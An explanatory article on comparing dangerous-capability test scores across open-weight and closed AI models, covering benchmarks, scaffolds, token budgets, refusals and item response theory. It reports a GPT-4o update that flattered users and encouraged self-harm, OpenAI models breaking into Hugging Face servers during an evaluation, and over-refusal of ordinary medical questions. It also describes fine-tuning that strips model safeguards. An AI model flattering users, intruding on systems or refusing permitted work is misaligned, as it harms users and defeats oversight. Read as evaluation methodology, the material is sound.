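# Comparing dangerous-capability test scores across open-weight AI model families

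## What is being compared, and why open weights matter

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do tasks that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological or chemical weapon. Governments, AI companies and academic researchers run these tests and use the scores to compare models. In July 2026, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published comparisons of three recent Chinese models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3) with leading American models on tasks related to cyberattacks.

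The three Chinese models are open-weight. A model's weights are the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts to represent what the model has learned (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, stay private, and users reach the model only through an interface the developer controls. "Open weight" differs from "open source", which refers to public source code, though some models are both. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) describes a spectrum of access, from models a company keeps for internal use to releases that include weights, data and code. Zhang puts the important boundary where the weights become downloadable, because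 the developer's control ends there.

Developers usually release models in families, which are groups of models that share a line of design and training. Examples include Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Evaluators test individual models, so "Kimi trails GPT" means that one Kimi release scored lower than one GPT release under one set of conditions. The next Kimi may score much higher, and a smaller one much lower.

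### Kinds of test

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Evaluators test for such capabilities in several formats, which differ a good deal in how closely they resemble the harmful activity.

The simplest format is the multiple-choice question. A harmless example asks which part of a cell produces most of its usable energy and offers the nucleus, ribosome, mitochondrion and cell wall as answers. GPQA, a public benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses its "Diamond" subset, which keeps only questions that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong. Multiple-choice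 questions are easy to mark and test knowledge and reasoning, but right answers don't show whether a model could carry out a long practical task.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model must find a hidden string, the "flag", by exploiting a flaw in a system built for practice. For example, a training website might store the word "guest" in each visitor's browser and never check whether the visitor has changed it. A player who changes the word to "admin" sees a page with the flag. CAISI's CTF-Archive benchmark has 285 difficult puzzles from a teaching platform at Arizona State University, and the score is the percentage the model solves.

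In exploit-development tasks, a model starts from a known flaw and must write code that takes advantage of it. In a toy version, a small program reads a name into a space reserved for sixteen characters without checking the length. The model has to write an input that overruns the space and makes the program print a greeting it would otherwise never print. Real tasks are much harder. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn partial credit without completing an attack, because progress is scored with sixteen markers that range from reaching the faulty code and reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code.

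A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. A very small one might imitate a bakery's office: the model starts on the till, finds a password in a saved note, uses it to log in to the file server and copies a recipe. "The Last Ones", the range used in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, has 32 steps across roughly 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The score is the average number of steps completed. Ranges come closest to a real operation, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive tools, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a path to the goal.

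All four formats can run automatically, which makes it practical to test many models on the same tasks. Other methods that Zhang names are expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for harmful behaviour, and human uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, CAISI recommends automated benchmarks particularly where time, expertise or money is short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

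A model usually has scores from several of these tests. Together, the scores form a benchmark profile, which covers only the tasks and conditions tested. Each row below shows part of a profile, with percentages from CAISI.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (knowledge) | CTF-Archive Diamond (puzzles) | ExploitBench (exploit development) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 91.4 | 39.3 | 21.4 |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 90.9 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
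| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 95.5 | 70.5 | 40.7 |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 92.9 | 65.6 | 57.2 |

Which model scores best depends on the test. GPT-5.5 leads on the puzzles, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview leads on exploit development. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 have similar scores on the science questions, within CAISI's margins of uncertainty, but their scores on exploits are far apart.

### Why two scores of 60% may not match

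The figures in that table come from one evaluator. Readers often have only separate reports from two developers, and the percentages in them can't be compared directly because the tests may differ in difficulty. Suppose one developer tests Model X on 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. Model X solves 60 of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, so it scores 60%. Another developer tests Model Y on 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. Model Y solves all the easy tasks and half of the hard ones, so it also scores 60%. If the models swapped tests and kept the same success rates on easy and hard tasks, Model Y would score 90% and Model X would score 15%.

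Even on the same tasks, a model's score can vary. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, tend to be lower than those of other evaluators. CAISI thinks the likely causes are differences in the instructions given to the model, the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps) and the token budget (the limit on how much text the model may read and write). On mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies. On ExploitBench, CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 in its own report, but 24% in its joint assessment with UK AISI. Some published differences between models are no larger than that gap.

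The percentages may also measure different things. The CTF-Archive score is the share of puzzles fully solved, whereas CAISI's ExploitBench score is the share of all available markers captured, so 40% on one has no fixed relation to 40% on the other.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

Evaluators deal with these problems by calibrating scores, but the word has several meanings in AI research.

One is to place different models on a common scale by giving them shared tasks. In the example above, giving both models a few of the same tasks would have revealed the difference in difficulty between the two sets. CAISI does this with item response theory, a statistical method borrowed from school exam analysis that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together.

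Calibration can also mean anchoring a score to something outside the test, such as human performance. UK AISI sorts 70 of its narrow cyber tasks (short tasks that each test a specific skill) by the experience a person would typically need. It rates 18 as suitable for a technical person with no security background, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. In biology, Zhang cites an OpenAI study in which the best models came within five percentage points of an estimated human-expert score on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Both anchors show how hard the test questions are for people, but neither establishes that a model is equivalent to such a person at work.

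The anchor can instead be a reference model with a known score and release date. CAISI placed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, close to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capability and close to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability. Claims that a model is a certain number of months "behind the frontier" rely on this kind of anchor, and one model can have different anchors for different capabilities.

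The remaining meaning of "calibration", and the most common in machine learning, concerns stated probabilities. A model is well calibrated in this sense if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Z.ai's prompt for mathematics tests asks GLM-5.2 for such a confidence figure, but CAISI reports only how many answers were right. A model can be excellent at judging its own certainty and poor at exploiting software. Comparisons between model families need the common scale and the outside anchor, so "calibration" refers only to those from here on.

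### What open weights change

The same tests serve for open and closed models, but what follows from a score depends on how the developer releases the model.

Developers cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

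A company that hosts a closed model can monitor requests, filter out harmful ones and ban users. Someone who runs downloaded weights on private machines can leave out these system-level safeguards. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with such safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do, but the publicly available versions have them on. The table above therefore compares the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could get from each one. A weaker open model may be more useful to some attackers than a stronger closed one that blocks their requests.

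Users can also modify the model itself by training it further, either to remove model-level safeguards, such as its refusal of harmful requests, or to add skills it lacked. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make removing them laborious. An attacker may therefore use a model that differs from the one the evaluators tested.

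All this makes testing before release more important, but few developers do it thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four practices they checked for, and most met none. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber or safeguards benchmarks, so outside testers had to supply them.

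The same openness that creates these problems also brings benefits. An organisation can host the model privately, without sending data to the developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw that copy. The organisation may also pay much less. UK AISI put the cost of one long cyber-range run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper models did not get as far through the attack. Researchers benefit too. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, identifies two uses that mostly require the weights, and some safety research depends on both: training a model further for a particular purpose, and examining its internals to interpret how it works.

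Defenders have used open-weight models in at least one well-documented case. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into servers at Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had done it during an internal evaluation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company's systems.

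Cases like this are part of a current policy dispute. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from NVIDIA that many technology companies signed, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers and that wide scrutiny improves safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the opposite effect on safeguards seemed to him at least as likely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, favouring openness where developers and governments can manage the risks responsibly. The Hugging Face case supports the argument about access for defenders, but does not show how that benefit compares with the help the same model gives attackers.

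### Four claims of rising strength

Participants in this dispute often cite test scores, and the same score can appear in support of quite different conclusions. Four of them, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. A beat B on this test.
2. A is more capable than B in this domain.
3. A would help an attacker more than B.
4. Releasing A is too risky.

In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. If both models had the same tasks under the same conditions, "Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on this test" only describes the result.

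The claim that Kimi K3 is more capable at cyber tasks goes further, because it covers tasks that nobody ran. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, all on flaws in one piece of software. The two institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability on that benchmark alone, so they gave the estimate a wider margin of uncertainty. The cyber range results give some independent support for the claim, since Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

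Whether Kimi K3 would help an attacker more depends on the attacker. CSIS points out that a novice, a trained expert and a state programme start with different amounts of skill, money and access, so the same model removes different obstacles for each. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, but the evaluators had given it a foothold in the network. A criminal who cannot get that far alone gains less from the model's skill at the later steps. Price, hardware and safeguards also matter, and a capability score does not include them.

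Deciding whether a release is too risky takes a judgement about values as well as evidence, because two people could accept every score and still disagree about how much added risk is tolerable when the release is permanent. Much of the argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. Moonshot AI later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reported. Assessing that decision means asking what the model adds for attackers who could already download GLM-5.2, and what it offers defenders and researchers. Low scores do not prove that a release is safe, either. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Mila institute in Montreal, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

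## Giving every model the same test

Even the weakest of those four claims, that one model beat another on a test, requires that both models were tested under comparable conditions. Evaluators make many choices before testing begins, and some can change a score by more than the gap between two models. CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 is a useful example because its appendix describes most of these choices.

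### Hosting and numerical precision

To test a closed model, an evaluator sends requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. If the weights are open, the evaluator can use the developer's service, pay another company that hosts the model, or download the weights and run them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It warned that tests through the developers' services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

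An evaluator that hosts the model itself knows exactly which weights it tested and that no outside company has added filters. But it has to configure the software correctly, because a mistake lowers the score and makes the model look weaker than it is.

Size is one reason it is difficult to give every model the same test. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes. That is 16 bits per parameter, and storing each parameter in 8 bits halves the total. An H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold the 8-bit version but not the 16-bit one.

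The saving comes from rounding the parameters, which engineers call quantisation. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and eight bits only 256, so a parameter of 0.1234 might become 0.125. Fine rounding usually does little harm, but coarse rounding makes a model worse. CAISI used the 8-bit version, FP8, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. CAISI chose to test the model as people normally use it, even if the 16-bit version is slightly stronger. With a closed model, the evaluator generally can't choose the precision or find out what it is.

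CAISI checked its installation of Z.ai's model by rerunning two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026, and got matching results. A serious configuration error would probably have shown up. However, both tests require only short answers, so they are a weaker check for tasks where a model works through hundreds of steps and small errors can accumulate. CAISI could not run the same check on a cyber benchmark because Z.ai had published no cyber scores.

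### Sampling settings and prompts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Evaluators can adjust this process.

Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A setting called temperature makes the choice more or less predictable. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are, while at 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Another setting, top-p, removes the least likely candidates. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps only the first two tokens, which together reach 90%.

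Raising the temperature makes a model's answers vary more from one attempt to the next, which can help when it has several attempts at a puzzle but can hurt when one wrong character breaks a program. The best values differ between models, so giving every model the same temperature may favour some of them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with the values Z.ai recommends. It also followed Z.ai's advice on the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the task), how much text the model could take in at once, and keeping the model's earlier reasoning available to it. CAISI set the model to reason for as long as possible before answering.

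Prompts can matter as much as any of these settings. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without Z.ai's mathematics prompt, which only asks for an explanation, then an exact answer, then a confidence figure. That is a large difference on these three tests, because all five models in CAISI's results table scored between 95% and 100% on each. GLM-5.2 was level with the others when it had the prompt, but would have come last on every test without it.

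CAISI does not explain why the prompt helps. The prompt may lead the model to reason more carefully, or it may only make the final answer easier for the marking software to find, in which case the higher score would not reflect better mathematical ability. CAISI also does not say whether it gave the other models the same prompt.

### The scaffold

Puzzles and exploit tasks require a model to run commands and respond to the results, so the evaluator needs a scaffold to connect the model to its tools. CAISI used ReAct, a simple and common design, in the version built into Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. The model writes its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. For ExploitBench, CAISI adjusted this scaffold to closely match the benchmark's public version.

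More elaborate scaffolds can divide the work among several copies of a model, supply specialised security tools, or make the model check its findings. Tencent (2026) tested one such scaffold on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. With GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, it solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0%) with one attempt at each. Z.ai had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool. The scaffold may not account for the whole 15.3-percentage-point gap, because both companies were reporting on their own products and other settings may have differed.

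Even so, the gap is large compared with the differences people usually attribute to models. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, which it trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym. If the scores are comparable, an older model in a specialised scaffold did about as well as one two releases newer.

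Published rankings often mix models and scaffolds. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep, in which models looked for a flaw that lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. The score, F1, rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups using Claude Code, at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own purpose-built pipeline scored between 53% and 61%. GLM-5.2 also solved 28 of 59 puzzles from another company, Graphistry, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's own scaffold solved 35. Such results are not a clean comparison of models, as eWeek points out about the Semgrep test, but they do help a buyer choose between complete products.

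### Token budgets and attempts

A model working through a scaffold could continue almost indefinitely, so evaluators set a limit. CAISI allowed 300 messages per task on ExploitBench, one million "weighted tokens" on its capture-the-flag puzzles, and 500,000 weighted tokens on the software-repair tasks in SWE-Bench Verified.

The weighting is needed because models reread a great deal of text. A model keeps no memory between steps, so the scaffold normally sends it the whole conversation again each time. Suppose a model works on a puzzle for 50 steps, and at each step it writes 4,000 tokens and receives 12,000 tokens of new material from its tools. By the end it has written 200,000 tokens and received 600,000 new ones. With all the rereading, though, its total input comes to roughly 20 million. CAISI counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%:

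| Kind of token | Number | Weight | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 |
| Unique input | 600,000 | 23% | 138,000 |
| Total input | 20,000,000 | 2% | 400,000 |
| Sum | | | 738,000 |

This run would be within the limit for a capture-the-flag puzzle but over the limit for a software-repair task. New material counts at 25% the first time the model reads it, because it belongs to both input categories, and at 2% each time after that. The weights roughly follow what companies charge, which is more for producing text than for reading it, and little for rereading it.

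Under other counting rules, the same run would total 800,000 tokens if each token counted once, or about 20 million if every rereading counted in full. Readers therefore need to know the rule before comparing CAISI's limit with, for example, the 2.5 million tokens per attempt that UK AISI allowed on its narrow cyber tasks.

A low token limit can hide a model's abilities. UK AISI checked for this by running its full set of 96 narrow tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task. The higher limit may have raised every model's scores, but the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before.

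Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how the evaluator combines the results. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average success rate is 20%, but the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about 67%. Two evaluators could therefore publish very different figures for the same model and task. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each narrow task and reported the average success rate. On its cyber range, it averaged ten runs and labelled best attempts separately. The average better measures reliability, though the chance of at least one success may be more relevant to an attacker who can retry easily without being noticed.

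### Refusals as missing data

Some models refuse to attempt dangerous tasks, and an evaluator has to decide how to score these refusals. The simplest approach is to mark a refusal as a failure, which lowers the score of a model that might have succeeded.

Suppose a test has 60 mild tasks and 40 alarming ones. Model P would solve 48 of the mild tasks and 12 of the alarming ones if it attempted everything, for a score of 60%, but it refuses all 40 alarming tasks. Model Q refuses nothing and solves 55 of the 100.

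If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, Model P scores 48% and appears weaker than Model Q. If the evaluator leaves out the refused tasks, Model P scores 80%, because the remaining tasks are easier for it. Neither figure is close to 60%. The results alone show only that Model P would solve between 48 and 88 of the tasks.

A refusal belongs in the score if the test is meant to find out what an ordinary customer can get from the model, but it should be treated as missing data if the test is meant to measure capability.

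The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses) in an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark on it. Scoring those refusals as failures would have made GLM-5.2 look far more capable than Opus 4.7, even though the test had mostly measured willingness to do the tasks. The same article puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks, but the cyber estimate for Opus 4.7 can't come from a complete run of this benchmark.

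CAISI avoided much of the problem by switching off the closed models' system-level safeguards for its capability tests. GLM-5.2 had no such safeguards because CAISI hosted it. All the models kept their model-level safeguards, including any refusals they had learned in training, and CAISI did not test copies with those refusals removed.

In one sense this treats the models alike, since each ran with only the safeguards trained into it. But only GLM-5.2 is available to the public in the form CAISI tested for capability. To measure safeguards, CAISI separately tested the public configurations of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so its report has results for two versions of each of those models. A high exploit score for one version does not mean the other would give the same help.

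Learned refusals could still lower a capability score. They probably did not lower GLM-5.2's score on exploit development, because the model never refused in CAISI's separate safeguards test on ten ExploitBench tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's narrow tasks, mainly those on reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its original code. UK AISI got past these refusals by retrying the tasks a few times.

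Repeated attempts may not help if a filter blocks the same request every time. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and scaffolds, and the companies' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs got far enough for the model to work on the task. The refusals also depended more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it. A routine task with a suspicious keyword might be refused, while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file went through. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the missing tasks are the most dangerous ones or a random sample.

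Refusals can leave gaps in the results of even harmless tests. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on standard medical exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology, and on questions that ask for a diagnosis of inherited metabolic diseases from lists of symptoms. Anthropic describes its biology filter as aimed at material that could help malicious actors, which does not fit these questions. The researchers had access only to the model's replies, so they could not tell whether that filter or something else had caused the refusals. An evaluator with the same limited access doesn't know whether switching off the system-level safeguards would fill the gaps.

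### Equal settings or equal effort

Giving every model identical settings makes a test easy to describe and repeat, and prevents an evaluator from helping a favourite. The comparison can still be unfair, because the same settings can suit one model better than another.

Suppose a second model also solves the puzzle from the 50-step run in 50 steps, but writes 8,000 tokens at each step instead of 4,000. With more of its own text to reread as well, it would need about 1.04 million weighted tokens in total. It would reach CAISI's limit of one million at step 49 and get no credit for the puzzle. Whether that is unfair depends on the question the test is meant to answer. The second model is less efficient, but someone willing to pay slightly more could have had the solution.

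The same token budget also costs more with some models than with others. UK AISI compared costs at advertised prices on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. A task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 44 DeepSeek runs. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A comparison at equal cost would give the open-weight models more attempts or more time, though this might not help on every task. On the cyber range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

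The alternative is to tune the set-up for each model, using the prompt, scaffold and budget that bring out its best performance. Evaluators call this elicitation. It gives a better estimate of what a determined user could achieve, but it is hard to do equally well for every model. An evaluator may have spent a year learning which instructions suit Claude, but have only a week with a new release from Z.ai. Spending the same number of working days on each model would not fix this, because the evaluator already knows one better than the other. A model may also score higher because its developer published better advice on how to use it.

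CAISI compromised by using the same scaffold and budgets for all models on most tasks that required tools, but giving GLM-5.2 the sampling settings and mathematics prompt that Z.ai recommends. This approach avoids obvious mistakes in running the model but doesn't try to find its maximum performance.

UK AISI did no special elicitation or optimisation for the open-weight models, and says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" their maximum capability. It did not publish a tuned run for comparison, so "slightly" is a judgement. Tencent's result with GLM-5.1 suggests that a specialised scaffold can improve performance considerably on some tasks. The effect on the gap between open and closed models is less clear, because closed models might also improve with a better scaffold.

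Comparing results from evaluators with different set-ups helps show how much these choices matter. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, uses the company's own tests and places GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI's cyber results and UK AISI's narrow tasks also place it close to Opus 4.6. This agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one set-up explains the placement, but all three evaluators could still have made the same error, such as putting less effort into eliciting GLM-5.2's capabilities than those of the closed models.

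## Putting different models on one scale

Even when every model is run under comparable conditions, the results are hard to summarise because older models may have no scores on the newest tasks and some models have scores on only a few benchmarks. CAISI handles this with item response theory (IRT), treating AI models as students taking an exam and benchmark tasks as the questions.

### Ability, difficulty and odds

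CAISI uses the simplest form of IRT, known as the one-parameter logistic model or the Rasch model. It gives each AI model an ability, θ (theta), and each task a difficulty, δ (delta), on the same scale. The chance that the AI model solves the task depends only on the gap between the two:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This formula is called the logistic function, and e is about 2.718. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

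The formula is simpler when written in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with an 80% chance has odds of 4, because success is four times as likely as failure. In these terms:

odds of success = e^(θ − δ)

One extra unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by 2.718 on every task. To compare models A and B on one task, divide A's odds by B's. The difficulty appears in both and cancels:

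odds for A / odds for B = e^(θA − θB)

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, point out that the comparison then comes out the same whichever task an evaluator picks. This is convenient, but it is a strong assumption. If model A has three times model B's odds of solving an easy password puzzle, the formula requires the same ratio on the hardest browser exploit. That may not hold if a developer trained one of the models heavily on one kind of task.

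### Estimating both at once

Evaluators have to infer each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty from a table of test results, with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for success or failure. The software starts with a guess for every ability and difficulty, calculates how probable the observed results would be if those guesses were right, and adjusts the guesses to make the results as probable as possible.

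The one-parameter model fits best when the predicted number of successes for each AI model and each task equals the actual number. If an AI model solved 60 tasks but the current estimates predict 52, the software raises its ability estimate. If 10 AI models solved a task but the estimates predict 14, the software raises the task's difficulty estimate. Each change affects the other predictions, so the software repeats the process until all the totals match.

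When models attempt the same equally weighted tasks, only the total number solved affects their estimated ability under one-parameter IRT, as Truong and Koyejo prove. A model that solved the 50 easiest tasks gets the same ability estimate as one that solved 45 easy tasks and the five hardest, although those five might be what worries a security agency. One-parameter IRT therefore ranks models that attempted the same tasks in the same order as a simple count would. It is more useful when models have attempted different tasks.

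### Linking models through shared tasks

Suppose three models have attempted two sets of tasks, and all the tasks within a set are equally difficult.

| Model | Task set 1 | Task set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not tested |
| B | 50% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 50% |

On set 1, A's odds are 2.7 times B's. On set 2, C's odds are also 2.7 times B's. A and C are therefore both one unit above B and level with each other, even though they have no tasks in common and A has the higher percentage. B's lower score on set 2 also shows that set 2 is one unit harder than set 1.

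Without B, the remaining results fit perfectly either if A and C are equally capable and set 2 is one unit harder, or if C is three units better than A and set 2 is four units harder. Testing A on a thousand more tasks like those in set 1 would not help, because nothing connects its results to C's. The evaluator needs a model that has attempted both sets, some tasks that both A and C have attempted, or a chain of such links. Otherwise, comparing A and C requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that the two sets are equally hard.

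Even when everything is linked, the formula determines only the gaps between abilities and difficulties. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves those gaps, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Evaluators have to choose a zero point by convention, much as mapmakers measure height from sea level.

CAISI links the models it compares partly by retaining old benchmarks. The overall fit in its July assessment of GLM-5.2 covers 35 models and 15 benchmarks. CAISI describes six of the benchmarks as historical, including two on cyber tasks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. The old tasks may be easy for recent models, but the results help to place older models on the same scale.

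The set of benchmarks changes between reports. The fit CAISI published in May used 16 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning that does not appear in the July assessment. Subtracting a May estimate from a July one could be misleading because the two fits use different tasks and may have different zero points.

IRT can also fill gaps in a model's results. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), CAISI reports a score of 32% on the CTF-Archive hacking puzzles. This score is partly a prediction, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the puzzles. If other models' results have established how hard each puzzle is, DeepSeek's performance on some of them indicates how it would probably do on the rest.

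Some evidence suggests that small subsets of questions can work well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. On several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate its score, which reduced the amount of testing by 97–99%. These benchmarks measure how safely a model behaves, such as how readily it refuses requests, so the result may not hold for long hacking puzzles.

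### CAISI's point scale

CAISI converts abilities from the formula's units into points. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so one unit of ability is about 174 points. The convention comes from Elo ratings in chess. Truong and Koyejo show that the formula for one player beating another has the same form as the Rasch model, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty. CAISI's scale in effect treats each task as an opponent. Its numbers are unrelated to chess ratings or to the ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

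In May, CAISI published estimates for four models. The last three columns of the table show each model's predicted performance, calculated with the formula, on a hard, a medium and an easy task. Difficulty is defined by how often DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task.

| Model | CAISI estimate, with 95% margin | Odds compared with DeepSeek | Hard task (DeepSeek 10%) | Medium task (DeepSeek 50%) | Easy task (DeepSeek 90%) |
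|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 14.1 times | 61% | 93% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 times | 26% | 76% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 times | 8% | 43% | 87% |

GPT-5.5's figure for the medium task comes from its lead of 460 points over DeepSeek. Dividing 460 by 400 gives 1.15, and 10 to the power of 1.15 is 14.1. DeepSeek's odds on the task are 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14.1, which is a probability of 14.1/15.1, or 93%.

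The same 460-point difference corresponds to 51 percentage points on the hard task, 43 on the medium one and 9 on the easy one, so points don't convert to percentages at a fixed rate. CAISI also uses these estimates to say that DeepSeek is about eight months behind the frontier, but that requires release dates as well as scores.

### Why benchmark averages behave differently

The predictions in the table are for single tasks. A benchmark score is an average over tasks of different difficulty, so it doesn't follow the same curve.

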